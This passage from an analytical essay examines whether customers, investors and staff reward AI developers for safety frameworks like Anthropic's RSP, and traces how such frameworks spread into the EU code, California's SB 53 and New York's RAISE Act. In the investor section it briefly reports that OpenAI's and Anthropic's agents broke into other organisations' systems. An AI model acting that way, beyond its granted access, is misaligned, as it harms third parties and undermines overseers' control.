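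Researchers could also study real spending on a platform like Vercel, where customers can easily switch between developers. They would compare each developer's share of spending shortly before and after it strengthened or weakened its framework, at a time when nobody had released an important model or changed prices. February 2026 might have allowed such a comparison, because Anthropic removed its pledge to pause from the RSP that month. If customers had valued the pledge, some should have left, yet Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the following quarter. But Anthropic also publicly defied the Pentagon in February, so many customers may have come to see it as more principled just as it was weakening its framework.

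## Whether investors and employees reward safety commitments

Shareholders in an AI developer have a claim on its future profits, so they have more reason than customers to worry about an accident that might happen years from now. Many employees also own shares, and some took the job because they were worried about AI. Either group could reward a developer for adopting a strict safety framework, even if its customers have never read it.

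### How a commitment could change a company's value

A strict safety commitment could raise a company's value if it makes a ruinous accident or ban less likely, helps with hiring, or earns regulators' goodwill, but could lower it if it slows growth.

Suppose a company's profits grow by 5% a year, investors want a return of 10%, and each year there is a 2% chance of a disaster that ends the business. The company is then worth roughly 1 ÷ (0.10 + 0.02 − 0.05), or 14.3 times its yearly profit. A safety commitment that halves the chance of disaster raises this to 16.7 times. If the commitment also cuts growth to 4%, the value falls back to 14.3 times. On these assumptions, investors should accept a commitment only if it lowers the yearly chance of disaster by at least as many percentage points as it lowers growth.

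This calculation includes only the harm that reaches the company. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so if a model helped someone kill thousands of people, most of the loss would fall on others unless courts or regulators made the developer pay. The risk that AI kills everyone does not affect the choice between investments because, as thezvi points out, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically in that case.

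Risk-based insurance premiums, one of the tools that Trout lists, may not reward developers for reducing the risk of the worst accidents, because cover for those accidents may not be available. Anthropic told investors that "no single insurer", and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI accident, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

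### What Anthropic told investors about safety

In its prospectus, quoted by Boston 25 News, Anthropic warned that a serious accident at any frontier developer "could trigger broad reputational damage to the AI industry" and bring sweeping regulation. This happened to American chemical companies after Bhopal. Someone who buys Anthropic's shares because the company is careful therefore still bears the risk of an accident at a less careful competitor. Anthropic also said that competitors might not adopt similar safety measures, leaving dangers that its own measures could not fully reduce.

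Anthropic described its decisions about releasing models as judgement calls and did not promise to get them right. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that the company may discover a dangerous ability only after release and have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense". Investors therefore have a financial reason to want good testing, since finding the problem earlier would cost less. But NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic also acknowledged that its safety measures could slow its progress, and that its public-benefit purpose might lead it to delay or abandon business opportunities.

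The most specific disclosure about the RSP came on 2 November, when Anthropic amended the prospectus. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, the company now expected it might "imminently" meet the RSP's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Investors could take this as bad news, because crossing the threshold would bring extra safety requirements, or as good news, because it meant that Claude was speeding up Anthropic's research. So even a clear movement in the share price would not have shown what they thought of the safeguards.

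Professional investors have said little in public about how they value such disclosures. In a television interview quoted by The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*, Byron Deeter of Bessemer Venture Partners praised Anthropic's openness about risk, citing its "unique set of disclosures". His firm had already invested in Anthropic, so he stood to gain from a successful offering.

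### Anthropic's value before and after it dropped the pause pledge

On 12 February 2026, Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $380 billion. Twelve days later it removed its RSP's pledge to pause. In May it raised another $65 billion at $965 billion, overtaking OpenAI's valuation for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). In November it sold shares to the public at $83, and they closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading.

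| When (2026) | Value of Anthropic | Safety policy and promises |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | $380 billion | The pledge to pause was still in force |
| May | $965 billion | Anthropic had dropped the pledge on 24 February |
| Early October | Up to $2 trillion (investors' estimate) | Amodei had called for slower AI development in September |
| Late October | $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion (estimate) | Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October |
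| After 5 November | $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion (estimate) | The prospectus now said that an RSP threshold might be near |
| 18 November | About $1.5 trillion, at $83 a share | No change |
| 19 November | About $1.8 trillion, at $97.17 a share | Amodei promised to take as long as safety required |

The last two values include options and shares that employees have not yet received. Anthropic's issued shares alone were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal, and $1.3 trillion at the close. Private valuations usually include the options, so the larger figures are probably fairer to compare with the February and May valuations.

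Revenue growth can account for most of the increase in Anthropic's value shown in the table, so the increase is weak evidence that investors rewarded the company for dropping the pledge. Its value more than doubled within about three months, but its revenue also more than doubled between the first and second quarters. Anthropic was worth about 80 times its first-quarter revenue in February, about 84 times its second-quarter revenue in May, and, at the offer price in November, about 88 times its third-quarter revenue, the latest then known. This multiple rose by only a tenth over the period, while the company's value almost quadrupled. The policy change might have raised or lowered the value by several per cent, but these figures are too rough to show an effect that small.

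An earlier change to the RSP is no better a test. The 2023 policy promised that Anthropic would define the ASL-4 level, including its warning signs, before it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having published detailed warning signs for ASL-4. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had already replaced the promise. Investors who had not followed the revisions were unlikely to have reacted to the change on any particular day.

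### Why the estimates fell, and what buyers wanted

The reported reasons for the fall in investors' estimates of Anthropic's value that autumn have little to do with the RSP. According to The Paypers, potential buyers thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion in early October, but lowered their estimates after it briefed them on its finances. They lowered their estimates again after the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% on 5 November, and some considered a valuation of $1.1 trillion. Yeni Şafak, which dates the $2 trillion figure to mid-August, attributes the fall to slower growth. It also describes the risk of competing models becoming so similar that their prices collapse.

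Politics may have contributed to the fall in estimates of Anthropic's value. Technology shares fell after the midterm elections because investors expected the new Congress to crack down on the industry, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). In principle, regulation should hurt a developer less if it already has the required safeguards. Anthropic's framework did not prevent the fall, but the estimates might have fallen further without it.

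Demand recovered quickly. International Business Times' *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range* reports that Anthropic had trimmed the terms at the last minute to 825 million shares at no more than $78 each. It then sold about 980 million at $83, including more than 23 million owned by its founders.

The investors and analysts WGCU quotes talked mostly about growth. Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter asked for $5 billion of shares, considered Anthropic's offering one of the best ways to invest in AI applications. Andrew Rocco, an analyst at Zacks, pointed to the company's rapid growth and dominance. Malik Ahmed Khan of Morningstar thought its long-term success might depend on how quickly businesses adopt AI. None of the three gave the company's caution as a reason to buy, though investors may value it without mentioning it.

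Technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the offer price. These four supply Anthropic with chips or computing power, so they have a reason to finance a large customer whatever its safety policy. Their purchases are therefore weak evidence that investors value the RSP.

At the ceremony that opened trading on 19 November, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required, whatever the business pressure. The shares closed 17% above the offer price but 13% below their first trade of $111.50. These moves are weak evidence of how investors viewed the promise, because newly listed shares often swing like this and the promise itself was ambiguous. thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept embedded outside evaluators on its own but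 will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

### OpenAI and SpaceX raised record sums too

Investors do not insist on Anthropic's framework before investing. OpenAI, which has a different one, raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026). SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and has a third framework, raised $75 billion in June, or $85.7 billion including the extra shares its banks could sell. SpaceX was valued at about $1.77 trillion at its offer price, more than Anthropic was at its own offer price five months later. SpaceX also launches rockets and runs a satellite business, so its valuation is weak evidence of what investors think of xAI's safeguards.

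A strict framework might still help a developer raise money on better terms, but existing owners would gain little. Anthropic issued about 1.27 billion new shares in November, including the private placement. If its reputation for safety had increased the share price by 5%, the company could have raised the same amount with about 60 million fewer shares, less than 0.5% of all its shares. A higher share price probably matters more for recruitment, because developers pay their staff partly in shares.

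OpenAI's experience suggests that accidents can affect when a developer raises money. In July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had planned to list its shares that year, but WGCU reports that chief executive Sam Altman postponed the listing after the incident, and that California sued the company in November. Yeni Şafak gives another reason for the delay, that OpenAI wanted to see how the market received Anthropic. The Paypers reports that OpenAI was still seeking a higher valuation after the incident, at $1.25 trillion before new investment, 47% above its March valuation. Anthropic's agents had also broken into other organisations' systems, so investors comparing the two companies in the autumn had incidents to consider at both.

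### How to measure investors' reactions

Dates alone can't separate the effect of a policy from the effects of everything else that happened between two funding rounds. Economists isolate an event's effect with an event study, as Barnett and King did for chemical accidents. It measures a share's abnormal return, which is the part of its movement that the wider market does not predict. If a share normally moves 1.5 times as much as the market and the market rises by 1%, the share should rise by 1.5%. If it rises by 3.5%, the abnormal return is 2%.

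For safety frameworks, researchers would collect the dates on which listed developers or their owners, such as Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, unexpectedly strengthened or weakened a commitment, then look at how those companies' shares and their competitors' shares moved. If the leader's shares rose and its competitors' fell, investors would be expecting it to take business from them, the gain g in the two-firm game. If all the shares rose, investors would be expecting a shared benefit, b. If all the shares fell, investors might be expecting everyone to copy an expensive safeguard.

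Random price movements make small effects hard to detect. If a developer's abnormal return typically varies by 4% a day, researchers would need about 31 announcements for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 2%. If news leaked out gradually and they had to measure returns over five days, they would need about 157. Yet for a company valued at $1.3 trillion, a 2% effect is $26 billion, far more than any plausible cost of running filters. A framework could therefore be worth a great deal to shareholders even if researchers couldn't detect its effect from any single announcement.

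Anthropic's share price will be difficult to use at first as evidence of how investors view safety commitments, because unrelated trading can also move it. Employees and early investors can sell more shares as restrictions expire over the following year, and index funds have to buy at set times. Index fund purchases coincided with the 7% rise on the morning when Anthropic's delayed training run made headlines. Alphabet and Meta have longer price histories, but AI models are only part of their business.

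Anthropic had no public share price on 24 February, when it dropped its pause pledge, so a standard event study can't measure how investors reacted. Prediction markets might partly substitute for one. According to thezvi, the value they implied for Anthropic fell by about 4% on news of its third-quarter revenue. A similar market for February would be useful only if enough people were trading in it, and the dispute with the Pentagon, which came to a head the same week, could also have moved its price.

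### What shareholders can demand

Public shareholders could not make Anthropic tighten or loosen its framework even if they all agreed. Its seven founders together own about 10% of the company but hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder still at the company has one vote on how to use that share. Issuing more ordinary shares does not dilute the founders' voting power, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. The arrangement ends about three years after the number of remaining founders falls below three, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*.

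Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, so the founders alone do not control the board. But thezvi notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and thinks the Trust looks more like a good general governance body than one for AI safety. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board has a safety and risk committee, whose members were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

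This structure protects Anthropic from shareholders who might want it to release models faster. It also prevents shareholders who care about safety from holding the company to its RSP. Anthropic warned investors that its governance could lead to decisions that conflict with their "short-, medium- or long-term financial interests", so buyers at $83 knew that the founders might put something else first. Before the prospectus came out, PitchBook (2026), an investment-data company, gave Anthropic's governance a provisional score of 8.0 but thought the prospectus might move it anywhere between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range for anything it scored.

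Investors have some influence through future funding. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough to cover the $70.7 billion of computing and other commitments due within a year. But Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that those commitments total about $900 billion. If revenue disappointed, the company would need lenders or shareholders again, and they could ask for faster releases as a condition. Its promise to resist business pressure would then be harder to keep than in the month after it raised more than $100 billion.

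### Why staff join, stay and leave

Employees can hurt a developer more directly than shareholders can, because a researcher who leaves takes scarce skills to a competitor. According to Vox, Anthropic's seven founders all worked at OpenAI and said they left to build a company that put safety first. They left in 2021, two years before any developer had published a safety framework, so the promise of different conduct was enough to persuade them to go.

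SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in its *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. These figures fit the claim that a reputation for safety attracts staff, but Google DeepMind kept almost as large a share with a different framework, and engineers also like to join a company that is growing quickly and makes tools they use. The estimates predate the February 2026 revision of the RSP, so they can't show whether weakening it drove anyone away.

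Employees' shares make later retention even harder to interpret. Based on the valuations above, a share held in February 2026 had roughly quadrupled in value by the first day of trading, after allowing for new shares. The Paypers expected the listing to create thousands of paper millionaires among current and former staff. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day but had to keep most of the rest for up to 180 days. An employee who disliked the new RSP therefore had a strong financial reason to stay quiet until 2027.

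Anthropic also matches its employees' donations to charity, which might appeal to idealistic staff but is unrelated to capability thresholds. Rijo reports that this programme added $2.0 billion to the company's costs in the third quarter of 2026. Employees who pledge shares to charity receive most of the special staff shares, which carry votes on certain matters. These votes give staff a formal say in how the company is run that outside shareholders lack, at least until the founders' special share expires.

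### Whether staff respond to the document or the conduct

Having a safety framework did not prevent several well-known resignations over what a company did. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and soon joined Anthropic. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had published its Preparedness Framework five months before he resigned. It had also publicly promised Leike's field a fifth of the computing power it had secured at the time, so his complaint was about the company not keeping its promises.

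Anthropic has lost safety staff too. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research and was the first author of the *Constitutional Classifiers* paper, resigned on 9 February 2026, about two weeks before the company dropped the pause pledge. In his public letter he wrote about how hard it was, for himself and within the organisation, to let values govern actions. The letter does not establish a link between his resignation and the policy change.

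People who give up money when they leave provide stronger evidence of their motives. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take such shares away. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left in September 2026 before his shares had vested, according to NDTV, and warned that AI could kill everyone. Giving up those shares shows that Coxon's fear is sincere, but not that a stricter safety framework would have kept him at Anthropic.

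The same fear can also be a reason to stay. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to Wang and Soni, and he still works there. A researcher who expects someone to build dangerous AI anyway may prefer to work at the company that seems most likely to listen. Anthropic could then weaken its commitments and still keep its staff, as long as its competitors looked worse.

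Staff can also press for changes without resigning. A staff letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, and Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. The similar titles suggest management may have been listening, although Amodei could have reached the same view independently. Signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up unvested shares, so it is weaker evidence of what staff would give up for safety. The letter's title refers to the pace of AI development, which a framework affects only if the company enforces it.

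Departure records could help separate the two explanations. If staff value the document, departures should have risen after 24 February 2026, especially among the safety researchers most likely to have read the RSP. If they value the company's conduct, departures should follow events such as a rushed release, a skipped test or a cut in the safety team's computing power. Researchers would need to compare employees with similar vesting dates, because many people wait for their shares to vest before leaving. A survey could also ask AI researchers to choose between pairs of imaginary jobs that differ in pay, in the strictness of the employer's framework and in whether the employer has ever delayed a model because of it. The answers would show how much salary people say they would give up for a stricter framework, and how much more for evidence that the company follows it.

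## How written frameworks spread through the industry and into law

Twelve companies have published a safety framework, although customers, investors and employees have given developers only weak reasons to adopt one. Half of the twelve published theirs in February 2025, when a deadline they had accepted from governments arrived.

### From one framework to twelve

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. That month Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, asked the leading AI companies to set out their safety policies before a summit at Bletchley Park. *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (OpenAI, 2023), the company's reply of 26 October, said it was writing a Preparedness Framework. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* lists six companies that had answered by the next day: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI,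 Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Of the six, only Anthropic and OpenAI had a full framework by the end of the year. OpenAI released a trial version of its framework on 18 December.

Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024, when Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced its framework in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*. Four days later, at a second summit, in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Those without a framework promised to publish one before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025 (UK Government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024).

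The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets fairly demanding terms. Companies promise to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how they chose it, and give examples. They also promise not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below that point. But they may withhold commercially sensitive details, and the text contains no penalty for a company that does nothing.

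The South Korean internet company Naver and the American start-up Magic published frameworks later in 2024. Meta's is dated 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI published theirs the same month, although xAI's was only a draft until August. The chipmaker NVIDIA published its framework after the deadline.

Four more companies had joined the original sixteen signatories. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty never kept the promise. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, names six that published nothing: the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI), Inflection AI, Mistral AI, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The other two are IBM, which summarised its existing practices, and Samsung,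 which published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Williams and Freund still counted twelve frameworks in 2026.

### Why the companies published

The best evidence that a rival imitated Anthropic comes from OpenAI, which was plainly responding to an idea already in circulation. In its October 2023 reply, five weeks after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said it would not call its own policy a Responsible Scaling Policy because better algorithms can make a model much more capable without any increase in scale. In its framework, OpenAI (2023) credited other organisations for "publishing Responsible Scaling Policies" and encouraged the rest of the industry to do something similar.

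The same paragraph, however, describes the framework as a way of meeting commitments that OpenAI had made to the White House in July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its own framework. At the time of the Paris summit, OpenAI linked the framework to the Bletchley and Seoul summits instead. A company may explain its motives differently to different audiences, so an acknowledgement is only modest evidence of why it acted.

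The first version of Google DeepMind's framework also drew on several sources. A footnote in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* refers readers to a British government paper, a METR post, Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's. The timing suggests that the Seoul summit influenced it too. A commentator on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, found the document thin and hoped the company had rushed to publish it before the summit.

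For the companies that published later, the deadline explains the timing much better than rivalry does. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) traces its "genesis" to the Seoul commitments, and Meta (2025) described its own framework as in line with them. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* was more critical, noting that Meta had not published entirely at its own discretion. When Meta's document appeared, a forum commentator predicted in *Meta Frontier AI Framework* that several more companies would publish within a week to look as if they were meeting the deadline, and several did publish.

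Seventeen of the twenty eventual signatories had no framework when the Seoul summit opened. Two published one in the following eight months, six did in February 2025, one did later, and eight never did. By February 2025, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had been able to read Anthropic's policy for more than sixteen months. If fear of losing customers or staff to a more careful rival had been enough to make them publish, at least one of the three would probably have done so sooner.

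The deadline does not fully explain why companies published frameworks. Eight signatories ignored it, with no evident consequences. Every company on METR's list of published frameworks had signed the Seoul commitments, while Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed nor published, but companies already willing to write a framework would also have been more willing to sign. The commitments themselves drew on the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy. Anthropic may therefore have influenced Microsoft and Amazon mainly by giving governments an example of what to ask companies for.

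METR is another shared source. It published a post on responsible scaling policies on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic's announcement, and Google DeepMind thanked it for contributing expertise. METR began as the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, which tested GPT-4 for OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, before the model's release and before any framework existed. METR also offers to share sample drafts with companies and talk with them. Shared advice could make the companies' documents similar even if none of them cared what the others did, but it does not easily explain why six companies published in the same month.

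The companies may also have wanted to shape or prepare for a law they expected, though this was probably a secondary motive for the first versions. They had agreed to keep the White House commitments until regulation on the same subjects came into force. The European Union gave its AI Act final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened. The Act's duties for the most capable models were due to start in August 2025, which would have been a good reason to write a framework early that year. But Mistral, a French company that the Act was bound to cover, published no framework, and Meta refused to sign the Act's accompanying code five months after publishing its own framework.

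The European code seems to have mattered more for the revisions. The contents list of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) includes thresholds for loss of control and harmful manipulation, which the 2025 version lacked. These are two of the four risks that the code requires its signatories to assess, and the 2025 version already covered the other two, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

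OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic's two main rivals, both cited work of this kind. Anthropic's claim to have prompted them is therefore plausible for OpenAI, which followed after three months, and partly plausible for Google DeepMind, which took eight. For most of the other nine, Anthropic's example probably mattered less than their promise in Seoul.

### How much the later frameworks copied

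The three earliest frameworks share details that the companies would be unlikely to invent separately. All three schedule tests by growth in effective compute. Anthropic tested after every fourfold increase, OpenAI promised to test after any increase of more than twofold, and Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase. Anthropic and OpenAI both measured a model's help with biological weapons against what textbooks and search engines already provide.

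Ideas may also have travelled back to Anthropic. In December 2023 OpenAI defined "high" weapons risk as a model that could help someone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course. Anthropic's 2025 threshold, which refers to people with a "basic technical background", is quite close to this, though METR may have suggested both thresholds.

The frameworks differ more on what happens after a failed test. Anthropic's 2023 policy required a pause if safeguards were not ready. OpenAI's barred the release of any model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards, and further development of any that remained above "high". Google DeepMind wrote that it would put development or deployment on hold, or adopt further measures such as more precise tests, an alternative that leaves much more room to continue.

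METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks by topic. Recurring topics include capability thresholds, protection of model weights, safeguards on deployment, conditions for halting, and accountability arrangements. But frameworks that cover the same topics can make very different promises, and a comparison by topic cannot measure how strict those promises are.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They work for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates developers' risk management. They marked all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. A criterion that a framework does not mention scores 0%, one it partly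 addresses scores 25%, and full marks require an exemplary commitment. A framework scores less for saying "we may consider" than for saying "we will". One researcher marked the first three areas and another marked governance, then two more checked every score for consistency.

| Company | First published | Overall score from Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 34% |
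| OpenAI | December 2023 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 20% |
| Naver | 2024 | 10% |
| Magic | 2024 | 11% |
| Meta | February 2025 | 21% |
| G42 | February 2025 | 24% |
| Cohere | February 2025 | 8% |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | 18% |
| Amazon | February 2025 | 18% |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | 16% |
| NVIDIA | After the deadline | 16% |

The three companies that published frameworks before the Seoul summit score 29% on average, and the nine that published later average 16%. Most of the difference is due to Anthropic and OpenAI, and it is weak evidence because there are so few companies. Still, later adopters would score near 34% if they had matched the leaders' promises, and none scores above 24%.

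Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a framework combining the best existing provision on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. The gap is widest in governance, where the best provisions would score 75% and the median is 20%. Anthropic scores 75% for having a senior officer responsible for risk, while the median company scores zero. Seven of the twelve companies score zero on internal audit. The later adopters could have copied these arrangements from a public document without doing any new research.

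These scores need careful interpretation. The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, so a low score does not mean a company is careless. Stelling and colleagues check whether a promise exists, not how good it is, so a framework with a threshold set far too high could still score well. SaferAI also helped G42 write the framework that came third. Anthropic's scores are for its May 2025 policy, written before it removed its pledge to pause.

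Other raters rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead, mainly because AI Lab Watch considers what companies do as well as what they promise in their frameworks. The two can differ. xAI's framework commits it to share test results, for example, but the company released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them.

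Nobody has yet audited compliance with the frameworks across the industry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that no standardised external audit exists and that little information is public. The nearest substitute is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which studies an older set of commitments. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence that each of the 16 signatories had kept its promises by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer independently and agreed on 76% before discussing the rest.

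The average company satisfied 53% of the questions. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but that is inconsistent with its scores for individual companies.) These scores may be low partly because a company can guard its weights well without telling the public how.

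Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, averaged 74%, and the other signatories averaged 41%. Companies that signed in the first group, in July 2023, averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories were already behaving in line with the commitments. The same could be true of safety frameworks, in which case the companies that promise first and promise the most would have the least to change.

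Every company met the criterion for reporting its models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since companies advertise those capabilities. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government. One would expect this pattern if customers reward some disclosures and ignore others.

### From company policy to law

Between July 2025 and early 2026, legislators turned parts of these voluntary frameworks into legal duties. Anthropic claims the frameworks, including its own, helped inform the European code, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. All three do require a developer to write a framework of the kind Anthropic introduced. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315.

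| Measure | Main duty | Largest fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Assess and reduce severe risks. Signatories of the code give the EU's AI Office a framework | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if higher | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a framework and follow it | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |

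The European code is the most detailed of the three. A signatory must assess each of its most capable models for the four listed risks, set levels of risk that it will not accept, and report to the AI Office before releasing a model. In many cases it must also use independent evaluators. Signing is optional, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. Mistral had failed to publish a framework for the Paris summit, but by signing it agreed to a code that requires one. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

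SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that covers thresholds, safeguards, security and internal use of models, and explain any material change within 30 days. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and must not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks.

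California's law penalises a developer for breaking its own framework but lets the developer decide how strict that framework is. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less. Stelling and colleagues note that it also remains unclear what would count as a violation. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, and Stelling and colleagues judged it less comprehensive than the company's voluntary RSP of that time. If the state enforces only the compliance framework, some of Anthropic's other commitments will remain voluntary.

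The fine is also small for these companies. With revenue of $35 billion a year, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every fifteen minutes. The maximum European fine on the same revenue would be about $1 billion, which is large enough to affect a release decision.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, three weeks before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they signed the European code or an agreement with a federal agency, and several technology trade groups opposed the bill. In 2024, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required yearly outside audits. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed that bill, while Anthropic asked for amendments and then gave it cautious support.

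New York's law also became milder after legislators passed it in June 2025. The original version prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble California's, and the amendment removed the prohibition. However, the amended law gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result. A political fund called Leading the Future had meanwhile announced a campaign against Alex Bores, the law's sponsor in the state assembly, who was running for Congress. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the fund.

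The state laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Who gains when a framework becomes compulsory

A company that already meets a standard can benefit when a law forces its competitors to meet it too. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this "raising rivals' costs" in 1983. The company pays nothing new, while its competitors have to spend money, raise prices or delay products. A fixed expense hurts smaller competitors most. A $5 million-a-year compliance programme, for example, would take 1% of revenue from a developer with revenue of $500 million, but little more than 0.01% of Anthropic's.

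Whether a careful developer gains depends on what its caution was doing for sales. In the two-firm game, a firm that enforces alone earns 10 − c + g. If a law then makes its rival enforce as well, it earns 10 − c + b. It gains from the law only if the shared benefit b is larger than g, the sales it was winning by being different. With g = 3, c = 2 and b = 0, the law reduces its earnings from 11 to 8. If caution loses customers instead, so that g = −2, the law raises them from 6 to 8. (The game leaves out prices, which could rise when a rival's costs do.)

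Anthropic's support for these laws is somewhat at odds with the claim that strict commitments win business. A developer that profits from being the only careful one would prefer its rivals to stay careless. Support makes more commercial sense if caution puts a developer at a disadvantage, or if Anthropic thinks everyone gains a great deal when the whole industry is careful. The company may also simply believe that the laws will prevent harm. It is not possible to tell from the lobbying alone which of these motives applies.

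In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups. Regulatory capture is when an industry or company bends regulation to serve its own interests. The suspicion is reasonable in general, since established companies have often supported rules that newcomers found harder to meet.

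Amodei replied a week later that SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic would have no reason to harm start-ups, which are among its most important customers. The exemption is a strong answer to the specific charge, because a new company with a promising model and little revenue escapes the main duties. Those duties could still apply later, just as the company becomes a serious competitor.

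The law also did little to raise costs for Anthropic's large rivals, so it would have been a weak way to handicap them. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI had all published a framework before SB 53 passed. For them, the law mostly added the expense of reports and legal advice, and the risk of a modest fine.

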